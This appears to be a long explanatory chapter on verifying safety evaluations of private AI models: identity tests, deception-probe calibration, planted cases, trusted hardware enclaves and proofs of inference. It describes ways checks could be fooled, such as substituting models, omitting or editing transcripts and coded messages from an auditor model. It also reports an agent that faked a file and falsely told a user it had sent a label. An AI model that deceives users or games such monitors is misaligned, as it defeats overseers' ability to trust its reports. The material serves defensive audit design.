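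Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help in the last case. This is a serious weakness for safety evaluations, because a company that wants to look safe would probably substitute a close relative of the real model. The test usually catches the much smaller models that a company will substitute to save money.

### False accusations

These tests can also wrongly indicate that an honest provider has switched models. Changing the system prompt or switching off written reasoning alters the replies even when the model stays the same. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, tried six existing tests on honest services running Qwen3.5-27B. Three of them, including the 2024 equality test, rejected the service every time reasoning was switched off. Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because the replies really do differ.

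CertClaim starts from a list of the settings the provider may use and measures the claimed model under each one. It rejects the provider's claim only if no single setting explains all the evidence. Across 18 test situations, it distinguished substitutes from services running the claimed model with an average AUROC of 0.992. It did well even on versions of the claimed model with extra training, which are the most likely substitutes in a safety evaluation. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.877, on models made by blending the claimed weights with those of a close relative.

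An evaluator should get a written list of permitted settings before the test. Otherwise the developer can explain away any mismatch afterwards by citing a setting nobody had listed.

### When only the developer has the model

All these tests need a trusted sample of the real model's behaviour, and for a private model the only source is usually the company under inspection. The evaluator could ask several employees to send prompts through the interface they normally use, then compare the replies with those from the model in the evaluation. A match would suggest that the replies come from the same model. If the work lasts for weeks, the evaluator can repeat the comparison, or check whether the model has changed between two dates with a method that uses fewer tokens, such as the one in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

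If the company kept the random seeds that its software used to choose each token, the evaluator could also have the model regenerate some of the replies in the transcripts and compare them with the originals. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a shared seed makes a model's output almost fully predictable, which means far fewer wrong models could pass.

A mismatch doesn't show what caused it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Of 24 endpoints tested at three of these resellers, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the three resellers. Even so, Zhang and colleagues don't treat a difference in behaviour as proof of substitution, since an unreliable service could also cause one. They add that a pass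 covers only the period of the test. In the invented case, a match in December would be little evidence of which model staff used in June. Hardware that attests to which weights it loaded could give stronger assurance, but only if it was running at the time.

### Working out the true rate

Planted cases are test items whose answers the evaluator knows. Planted lies show the probe's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags. Planted honest transcripts show its specificity, the share of innocent cases it passes. With both numbers, the evaluator can work backwards from the flagged rate:

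true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the probe's specificity is 99.9%. If its sensitivity is 40%, the true rate in the invented case is

(0.004 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.003 / 0.399 ≈ 0.75%

If its sensitivity is only 10%, the true rate is 0.003 / 0.099, or about 3%. The same 200 flags are therefore consistent with about 375 deceptive transcripts or about 1,500. Reading the flagged transcripts wouldn't show which number is right, because in both cases roughly 150 flags are correct and 50 are false alarms.

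The estimated true rate is also very sensitive to specificity. It is zero at a specificity of 99.6% and negative at 99.5%. An evaluator who plants 1,000 honest transcripts and sees one false alarm can't rule out a specificity as low as 99.44%, so false alarms could account for every flag. Measuring a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 honest transcripts.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used software to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, describes the same problem. When only about one report in a thousand is a true case, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false cases than true ones. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports selected by an initial search, most of which were true cases. The evaluator can do something similar by reading all 200 flagged transcripts. If 150 contain lies and the probe's sensitivity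 is 40%, the estimated total is 150 / 0.4 = 375. This method doesn't require a precise estimate of specificity, but the readers must be able to recognise lies.

### How many cases to plant

To measure a sensitivity near 40% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² ≈ 92

planted lies. The sensitivity would then lie between 30% and 50%, and the true rate between 0.6% and 1.0%, if the specificity really is 99.9%. That may be good enough for a decision.

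Ninety-two planted lies are too few to test a weak probe. If the probe catches about 10% of them, its sensitivity could be from 4% to 16%, and the true rate from about 2% to 8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is here. The evaluator would need about 860 planted lies to measure the sensitivity to within two percentage points.

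A probe that flags nothing is even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied language models that review business agents' conversations and miss most of the problems. It concludes that a flag rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the conversations. It also warns against mixing units, so if the developer measured the probe's sensitivity on single replies, the evaluator can't use that number to correct a count of whole transcripts.

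### Who makes the cases

If the developer writes the planted cases, it can choose lies its probe already catches, but cases written by an evaluator may look nothing like the developer's real transcripts. A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to read a sample of real transcripts before writing new cases, then mix the two so that the developer's engineers don't know which are planted. The evaluator can also commit to the answer key by giving the developer a hash of it before the test.

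Planted cases can be hard to disguise. When Lu and colleagues gave a simple text classifier ten leaked examples of their own audits, it recognised at least 99.6% of the audits that used made-up programming tasks, but at most 1.1% of those that used real issues from software projects. Evaluators should therefore build planted cases from real work where they can. They also need new cases for each audit, because the developer's computers process every case and can keep copies.

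A planted lie also has to be a lie from the model's point of view. If an evaluator simply writes a false sentence into a transcript, the model may process it as someone else's mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement is false:

- Something earlier in the conversation, such as a search result, clearly contradicts it.
- The model says the opposite when nothing pushes it to lie.
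- The model's training taught it the opposite.

Even with these rules, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their dataset are wrong. That error rate hardly matters for training a probe, but it would make a measurement of specificity unreliable. If 0.74% of the cases labeled honest contained lies, a perfect probe would flag them all and appear to have a specificity of 99.26%. People would need to check every case labeled honest that the probe flags.

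### Whether planted lies resemble real ones

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their dataset as largely artificial, and the models they probed had written little or none of the text. The tasks in *AgentDecept* are closer to real work. Agents do everyday jobs in simulated apps under pressure, and each job also has a version without the pressure. A separate model then compares what the agent told the user with the record of what it did. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it created a text file with the same name and told the user it had sent the printable label.

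Lies like this are the model's own, and an evaluator can prove them from the record. But an honest model tells too few to test the probe. Claude Opus 5 was never deceptive in the runs where the judge reached a clear verdict, so an evaluator would struggle to collect 92 lies from it. The evaluator could train a copy to lie, but the copy's lies might be easier or harder for the probe to detect than the original's. Any model may also behave differently if it recognises a staged situation as a test.

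*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger calibration sample narrows the margin of error but still relies on the assumption that the sample represents the real cases. The evaluator can at least report sensitivity separately for each kind of lie. If the probe catches 60% of false claims about finished work but 10% of lies about the model's own goals, an average of 35% would hide the second, more worrying result.

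### What a second tool adds

A second probe, trained by someone else on different data, may catch lies the first one misses. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general-purpose probe improved on their baseline by only 0.032 in AUROC. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception could have improved on the baseline by 0.108, though they chose those probes after seeing the results.

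A second tool can also help measure the first tool's sensitivity on real lies. Suppose the second tool flags transcripts in the invented case, and readers confirm that 100 of them contain lies. If the developer's probe had flagged 40 of those 100, its sensitivity is about 40%. Dividing the probe's own 150 confirmed lies by 40% again gives an estimated total of about 375. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, then count how many of the next catch are marked.

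The method assumes that the two tools miss different lies. If both miss the same ones, the overlap is too large, the first probe looks better than it is, and the real total is higher than 375. Two probes trained on the same dataset probably miss many of the same lies. A probe and a language model that reads the text may have fewer misses in common, although the language model has trouble with lies that leave no sign in the text.

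### Spot checks on the records

A well-calibrated probe still gives the wrong answer if somebody has edited the transcripts. To check for this, the evaluator can pick records at random and compare each with an independent original. If a share p of the records has been altered, the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are altered, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. But a developer could cut the number of flags from 400 to 200 by editing only 200 of the 50,000 transcripts, or 0.4%. In that case, 300 checks would have a 70% chance of finding an altered record, and the evaluator would need about 750 checks for a 95% chance.

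The developer must not know in advance which records the evaluator will pick. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking how a company trained a model, draws its sample only after the company has committed to its records. It uses a public source of random numbers that isn't available until then. The evaluator in the invented case could do the same after receiving the hashes of the transcripts.

The comparison works only if the original is independent. It could be a copy on the employee's own computer, if the company can't edit it, or a hash that an outside party received on the day of the conversation. A second copy from the same database proves little, because the same person could have edited both. Comparing existing records also doesn't reveal conversations missing from the set.

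Spot checks can also cover the developer's judgements. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which the model's owner evaluates the large number of records that a claim requires, and the auditor evaluates only a small fraction of that number. This could save an evaluator a lot of reading when people must judge whether each transcript contains a lie.

### What the evidence file should contain

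The evaluator's conclusion will combine many pieces of evidence, and readers need to see which claim each piece supports. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how the form of the evidence affects a report. A small language model wrote audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, using different packages of evidence. Each entry in a package gave its source, content and caveats. Some packages included readings from inside another small model.

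Reports based on internal readings cited more than twice as many pieces of evidence as those based on notes on the passage, but the passage supported their claims less well, according to reviewers. Reports based on both were the most useful. Yoo then swapped in internal readings from the wrong case. In 39 of 60 reports, the conclusions were still mostly right even though the cited evidence was irrelevant. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The study didn't test human auditors, who may be more careful, but they too could accept a plausible conclusion without checking its evidence.

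For the 0.4% figure, a useful evidence file would include at least the following.

| Entry | What a reader can check with it | Caveat to state |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, probe, threshold and transcripts, with dates | Whether the developer committed before the test | A hash doesn't show which model staff used |
| Permitted settings and the results of the identity test | Whether the model's replies match the claimed model's | Who supplied the sample for comparison |
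| Number of planted cases, who wrote them, and results for each kind of lie | The sensitivity and specificity | How the cases differ from real transcripts |
| Counts of flagged, unflagged and unread transcripts | The flagged rate | Which conversations the set leaves out |
| Readers' verdicts on the flagged transcripts | The share of flags that are correct | How often the readers disagreed |
| Results from the second tool and the spot checks | Whether independent evidence agrees | What the two tools have in common |

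If the evaluator wants to use the planted cases again with another company, the file should leave them out, but including a hash of them would let a third party confirm later which cases the evaluator used. The evaluator can also use Yoo's swap to test the review process, by giving a colleague a copy of the file that contains another probe's calibration results. If the colleague approves the same estimate of the true rate, they haven't checked the calculation.

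## Running evaluations inside hardware that proves what ran

Comparing replies can give an evaluator good evidence of which model is answering, but a closely related model can still pass. A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers more direct evidence. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area, called an enclave, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It also signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software it loaded there. Checking an attestation from another computer is called remote attestation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) mentions that phones already use TEEs for biometric checks such as fingerprints. An evaluator and a developer can use a TEE to combine their secrets without revealing them to each other.

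### How remote attestation works

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor, which derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

In the invented case, suppose the evaluator wants to test the deception probe on planted lies without showing the lies to the developer, and the developer won't hand over the model's weights. The two could follow the steps below, which combine the procedures in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

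1. The machine starts the enclave. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the processor adds each hash to a running record: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer). The final value is the measurement, and a change to any layer changes it.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. The private key never leaves its encrypted memory.
3. The evaluator and the developer each send the enclave a random number. Each gets back an attestation that contains the measurement, the enclave's public key and their random number, all signed by the processor.
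4. Both sides check the attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks: the chip maker's certificates confirm the signature, the measurement matches the software the parties agreed on, and the random number is the one they just sent. The last check rules out a copy of an old attestation.
5. Each side uses the enclave's public key to set up a secret key that it shares only with the enclave. The developer encrypts and uploads the weights, the probe and the threshold, and the evaluator does the same with the planted cases and the answers.
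6. The enclave decrypts the files, hashes them and runs the test.
7. The processor signs a second attestation, which ties the hashes of the files to the result. The enclave then shuts down and its memory key disappears.

The evaluator can now compare the hashes in the second attestation with the ones the developer committed to earlier. If they match, the evaluator has measured the sensitivity of the right probe on the right weights.

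An evaluator needs to know which software a measurement corresponds to. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code into an identical program with an identical hash. Without them, an evaluator knows only that the enclave ran some fixed program. The software must also be unable to leak data. Enclave operating systems come with remote login disabled, because an administrator who could log in remotely could change the program after the attestation.

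### A slow early prototype

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge set six security goals for their system. An attestation should identify the model's weights and code and tie the result to an approved version of the audit. The weights and test data should stay secret, and the hashes and build instructions should be public. Nothing should carry over from one session to the next. Users should be able to confirm later that a reply came from the audited model.

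To meet that last goal, the developer has to keep running the model in an enclave after the audit. The enclave hashes the weights when it loads them and stops if they aren't the audited ones. Each reply then comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. If the developer in the invented case had run its staff's model this way, each of the 50,000 transcripts could have come with proof of which model wrote it, something the developer can't create afterwards.

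The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which limited it to ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run language models. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic chat. They then repeated the tests without an enclave.

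| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as running it on the GPU. Most of the difference came from the CPUs, which were about 22 times as expensive as the GPU even without an enclave. Adding the enclave multiplied the cost by 2.2, mainly because it needed a machine with twice the hourly price, and reduced the speed by only about 10%. Still, at 1.84 tokens per second, a 1,000-token reply takes nine minutes, compared with five seconds on the GPU.

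The compression is also a problem for evaluators. The system can compress a model inside an enclave and attest that the compressed version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model's accuracy was about 7 points lower, partly because of the compression and partly because the two set-ups allowed different text lengths. A deception probe trained on the full model might also give different readings on the compressed one.

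### What confidential GPUs cost now

Newer GPUs can be part of an enclave, which removes most of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected such confidential GPUs to reduce it to about five times normal. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. When they configured the software well, the protection slowed models by only about 1% to 3%. A model with 229 billion parameters, spread over four of the GPUs, slowed by about 1.5%.

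The protection encrypts data that moves between chips and hardly affects the calculations. Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13% of its performance because the GPUs exchanged so much data. Poorly configured software lost 30% to 40%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology, and they didn't test models spread across several machines. But their paired runs differed only in the protection, which is a sound way to measure how much it slows a model. A 3% loss of throughput would add less than half a cent to the GPU's $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, if a machine with the protection rented for the same price. A developer whose model fits on one machine can therefore no longer plausibly cite computing cost as a reason to refuse this kind of evaluation.

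### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the main aim was to keep test questions from influencing the model before the test. Evaluators who test a private model over the internet normally reveal their questions to the developer.

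The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), headed by Miles Brundage, ran one evaluation using prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both evaluations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, on a single Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud.

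OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried an earlier version in 2024, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that they used public material. The model was GPT-2 and the test data was five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had secrets at stake.

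Code was harder to protect than weights or prompts. Google's code for running the model contains trade secrets, but an evaluator who can't read the code can't tell whether it copies prompts out of the enclave. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions do simple things, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none can send data anywhere. Each side reviews what it can see, and the enclave runs the code only after both approve.

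The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, say that rebuilding the model entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI went ahead knowing that, as a result, it could neither inspect some of Google's code nor confirm that that code used only approved functions.

Only AVERI decrypted the prompts and replies from its evaluation, and its staff graded them. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the pilot showed the public that two organisations could run such a test, but not how safe the model is. According to Trask and colleagues, the main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

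### An enclave in the developer's own cloud

Enclaves protect customers from a cloud company, assuming the company doesn't conspire with the chip maker. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test, so AVERI had to rely on the chip makers, Intel and Nvidia, for protection from Google.

It also had to rely on Google for both the machine and the services that signed and verified the attestation. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But nobody else can rebuild the system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys.

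Google also had physical control of the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that TEEs aren't designed to resist someone who can tamper with the machine, so users must also trust the cloud company to guard it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a cheap physical attack that defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. An attestation doesn't show who has had access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that physical access needs a separate guarantee, which chip makers don't provide.

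None of this is evidence that Google looked at the prompts. The arrangement protects well against accidents, such as a log of test questions ending up in training data, and against a curious engineer. It is much weaker against a deliberate decision by the company to look at them, so the "cryptographic guarantees" that Trask and colleagues describe shouldn't be taken to rule that out.

Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would help, but the developer would have to trust that company with its weights. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so each party can choose the attestation it trusts. This makes a false result harder to pass off but a leak more likely, because attackers can steal the secrets by breaking any one of the TEEs.

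An evaluator would also want to know whether the weights in the enclave are the ones the public uses. For a released model like Flash-Lite, the evaluator could send harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the replies, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama.

### Running a probe in an enclave

The pilot examined only the model's replies, but an enclave can also run programs that read activations. Trask and colleagues mention activation probing as one reason some evaluators now ask for the model's weights. A linear probe would be easy to run in an enclave because it needs only multiplication, addition and the function σ, which could all safely go on the list of approved functions. The evaluator in the invented case could upload its own probe, run it over the 50,000 transcripts and receive the number of flags.

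The developer would worry most about the output, because a program that can read the weights could hide some of them in its results. If it returned a 32-bit score for each of 50,000 transcripts, the scores could carry 200 kilobytes of stolen information, while a single count between 0 and 50,000 could carry at most 16 bits. The developer will therefore prefer the count, though the evaluator would learn more from the individual scores about where the probe fails.

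Enclaves are less suited to exploratory work. A researcher using a sparse autoencoder might look at a few features, form a guess, and then look at others. In an enclave, both sides would have to approve the code for each look, and each output might leak something. An embedded evaluator can explore more easily, then use an enclave for tests that need repeating.

### An auditor in a box

A probe gives a score, but an evaluator may also want to know what the transcripts contain. An "auditor in a box" is a language model that runs in an enclave and reads private records in place of a human auditor. Both sides first write and sign a plan that lists the inputs, the code, the instructions to the model and the permitted output. The enclave runs only that plan.

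The model is open so that both sides can test how it responds to the instructions. If one side supplied a secret model, it could have trained the model to send coded messages in its answers, for example by raising a false alarm whenever the records mentioned a certain training method. But an open model makes one kind of cheating easier, because the developer can experiment on its own copy until it finds text that makes the model overlook a lie, then add that text to the transcripts.

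The last step of the plan is a simple program that lets only the permitted answer out of the enclave. In the strictest version, the answer is one bit, a yes or a no. The program in the invented case might output whether the model finds lies in more than 500 of the 50,000 transcripts (1%). Even if the model misbehaves, the evaluator learns at most one bit from each run.

Repeated runs can reveal much more. By changing the cutoff each time, an evaluator could use 16 runs to find the exact number of transcripts that contain lies, because 16 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities. A plan therefore has to limit the number of runs as well as the size of each answer.

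If the model wrongly answers yes, the developer can appeal by supplying more context or proposing a clearer question. The model considers the appeal inside the enclave, under instructions that both sides have signed, so the evaluator still doesn't see the records. A log of all appeals, including failed ones, would show whether the developer was trying one wording after another until something worked. Because false alarms can be corrected, the two sides can have the model flag doubtful cases.

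But the developer has no reason to appeal a wrong "no". If 1,000 transcripts contain lies and the model finds only 100 of them, the answer is "no", and the evaluator can't tell that it's wrong. The plan should therefore include planted cases, with a separate output for how many the model caught.

The developer could also feed the enclave selected or altered records. An embedded evaluator could reduce this risk by connecting the enclave directly to the developer's systems, then returning from time to time to check that the connection is still in place. Between visits, the enclave could rerun the same plan every week. Repeated runs seem more useful than a single audit, because most of the effort goes into agreeing on the plan. An open-source prototype can already run example plans in a real TEE.

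### Joining several attested steps

A realistic audit has several stages, and developers of attested audits have so far built a new protocol for each one. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides reusable parts that several parties can combine into a longer audit. Its examples include a confidential benchmark and a check in which two parties verify each other's capabilities. The prototype demonstrates the benchmark on Intel hardware.

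In the invented case, a chain of this kind might consist of three attestations:

| Step | Inputs with attested hashes | Attested result |
|---|---|---|
| Test the probe | Weights, probe, threshold, planted cases | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Run it on the records | Weights, probe, threshold, 50,000 transcripts | 200 flags |
| Correct the count | Results of the two earlier steps | Estimated true rate |

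The hashes of the weights, the probe and the threshold must match across the first two steps. If they do, the evaluator knows that the measured sensitivity belongs to the probe that produced the 200 flags. Without attestation, the evaluator would have to trust the developer on this or repeat the run.

Each extra step also adds a connection that could leak data. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that TEEs attest the code an enclave starts with but not the channels it shares with other enclaves or the host machine. One mistake in how any program uses these channels can expose the whole chain's secrets.

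### What an attestation leaves out

An attestation covers only what the hardware measures, and settings are easily left out. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail. The review cites a security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service that emphasised the danger of leaving settings unmeasured. In the invented case, if the probe's threshold were in an unmeasured settings file, the developer could raise it from 0.8 to 0.9 and get fewer flags without changing the attestation. The evaluator should require the threshold to be among the hashed inputs.

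Software can also change after the measurement. If an attacker takes over the enclave's operating system while it is running, the original attestation will still look correct. Designers try to prevent such takeovers by removing everything the enclave doesn't need, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in.

Even a perfect attestation doesn't show that the test was any good. If the probe catches only 10% of lies, the enclave will still produce a genuine, signed count of 200 flags, but most of the lies will be missing from it.

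An attestation also doesn't show what else the company is running. The software that manages the enclaves on a machine could start a second one with a different model and no monitor, and the first enclave could not detect it. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. An operator that hid 1% of that capacity could use it to perform 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days, enough to reach the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For the evaluator in the invented case, a single unreported research agent could matter more than a small error in the count.

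### The case for and against TEEs

Gloria Z wrote the review in June 2026 during a fellowship at MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but the review doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. The first argument for TEEs is that limits built into hardware are more reliable than promises. TEEs could also allow safety monitoring without mass surveillance, because an auditor can check that all conversations pass through a safety filter without reading any of them. Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an output without relying on a trusted chip, but they make producing the output several orders of magnitude slower.

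The review's most distinctive argument is that Apple, WhatsApp and Google have commercial reasons to fix many of the problems an auditor would face, because they already use TEEs in private AI services. Regulators could then add their checks to existing systems instead of persuading companies to build something new.

The review's main objection is that this requires trusting the chip makers. Anyone who obtained a chip's secret key, or could certify a false one, could sign an attestation for any software without having the chip. Outsiders also can't inspect how the makers design and manufacture their processors. Gloria Z hopes open chip designs will eventually help, but knows of no settled solution for the keys.

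Side-channel attacks are another concern. They infer secrets from a processor's behavior, such as its timing or power use, without breaking the encryption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats SGX, an earlier Intel TEE, as a cautionary example because researchers kept finding new weaknesses in it. The paper concludes that TEEs on AI chips still need research before governments can rely on them. It also warns that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes outdated, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

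Gloria Z regards the security flaws as numerous but fixable, and thinks the benefits justify more optimism about TEEs. That optimism is reasonable for the long run, but the commercial argument only partly supports it. A company selling a private AI service mainly needs to protect customers from a dishonest cloud operator or a rogue employee. It gains little by protecting them from a government with access to the data centre and influence over the chip maker, as the review acknowledges.

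Testing a company's model is easier than enforcing a treaty between rival countries. A TEE would reliably detect that an engineer had loaded the wrong version of the model, and would make it hard for an insider to alter the probe unnoticed. To forge a result, the company would need staff to attack its own hardware, which would be plain fraud and could be exposed if any of them talked. But a developer that wants a low number of flags has easier options, such as leaving the worst transcripts out of the upload. The enclave would still correctly attest to the result.

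## Checking results by proof or by recomputation

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it, and in Google's pilot the company under test had physical control of that chip. Two other methods check the calculation itself. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer supplies mathematical evidence that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. With recomputation, someone repeats part of the calculation on a separate machine and compares the results.

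### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could prove a model's score on a test while keeping the weights secret.

1. The developer converts the model into a long list of equations that describe every step of its arithmetic, and commits to the weights by publishing their hash. This produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
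2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way.
3. For each question, the developer creates a proof that weights with the published hash turn this question into this answer.
4. The developer publishes all the answers with their proofs. Alternatively, it creates one more proof, which shows that the earlier proofs are valid and that the answers add up to the stated score.
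5. Anyone can check the result with the verification key.

Publishing the model's answers lets readers calculate things the developer didn't report, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on some groups. The developer can instead reveal only the score. The weights stay secret either way, although the proof reveals the model's general design. A user who later doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it. The developer can answer users immediately and create the proofs afterwards.

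A proof can be much shorter than the calculation it checks because of methods such as sumcheck, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Sumcheck checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. The main part of a linear probe, w·x, is a sum of products, so a probe that reads 8,192 (2¹³) activations needs 13 rounds. In each round, the developer sends a simple polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number, which halves the number of terms left. After the last round, the verifier checks what remains against the commitments.

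A developer that lies about the total has to send a wrong polynomial at some point. For a sum of products, each polynomial has degree 2, and two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most at two points. If the verifier picks at random from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, the lie will almost certainly lead to a contradiction. In practice, the developer usually takes the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't need to be online.

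### What proofs cost

The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters. Proving the single step that produces one token took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. Checking the proof took less than three seconds.

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proofs take so much computation and memory. AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, but proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value in the model and commit to most of them, which can take far more memory than the model itself.

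Proving inference has since come to require far fewer resources. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* described another system the same month and compared it with FlashProve in a table that also includes zkLLM, a prover from 2024.

| System | Parameters | Proving time per 1,000 tokens | Weights stay secret? |
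|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 32 days | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 23 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 9 seconds | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware, and the first figure assumes that the developer proves tokens one after another. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random sampling of each token, while a FlashProve proof by default confirms only which single token the model assigns the highest probability after a given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice test in which each answer is a single letter. At FlashProve's speed, proving the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take one GPU about 2.6 hours.

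Proving a result still adds a large overhead to running a model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve, and Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. A company could accept this overhead for a safety test, but probably not for every customer's request.

Both systems also change the model slightly by replacing its usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the resulting version doesn't always produce the same words. Solberg found that the most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. For FlashProve, the mismatch was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Test scores seem less affected, since two of Sable's models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.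 But an evaluator who relies on such a proof should calibrate the probe on the whole-number version, because its activations will differ from the original's.

Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem in *FlashProve-Next* by proving the ordinary arithmetic that companies already use. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and the argument that the proofs reveal nothing is incomplete.

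A developer can also save money by proving only part of a run. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the developer commits to the whole calculation and then proves a random selection of the model's layers. The paper reports only one trial of this on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

### Running a sample again

Recomputation takes much less computation than proof because the checker only has to run the model, and only on a sample. As the model runs, the developer records its inputs, outputs and activations, and commits to them. The evaluator then picks some records at random, and the checker reruns the model on the same inputs on a separate machine.

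The developer can hand over one hash for all the records instead of a separate hash for each. It hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To open one of 50,000 records later, the developer supplies the record and about 16 other hashes, which are enough to recalculate the final one.

The main difficulty with recomputation is that whoever reruns the model needs its weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records hashes at the boundaries between blocks of the model, and the client reruns selected blocks inside a trusted execution environment. This keeps the weights secret but again requires trusting a chip maker. An embedded evaluator could instead rerun the model on a computer that stays in the developer's building, if the evaluator brought the computer or at least checked it.

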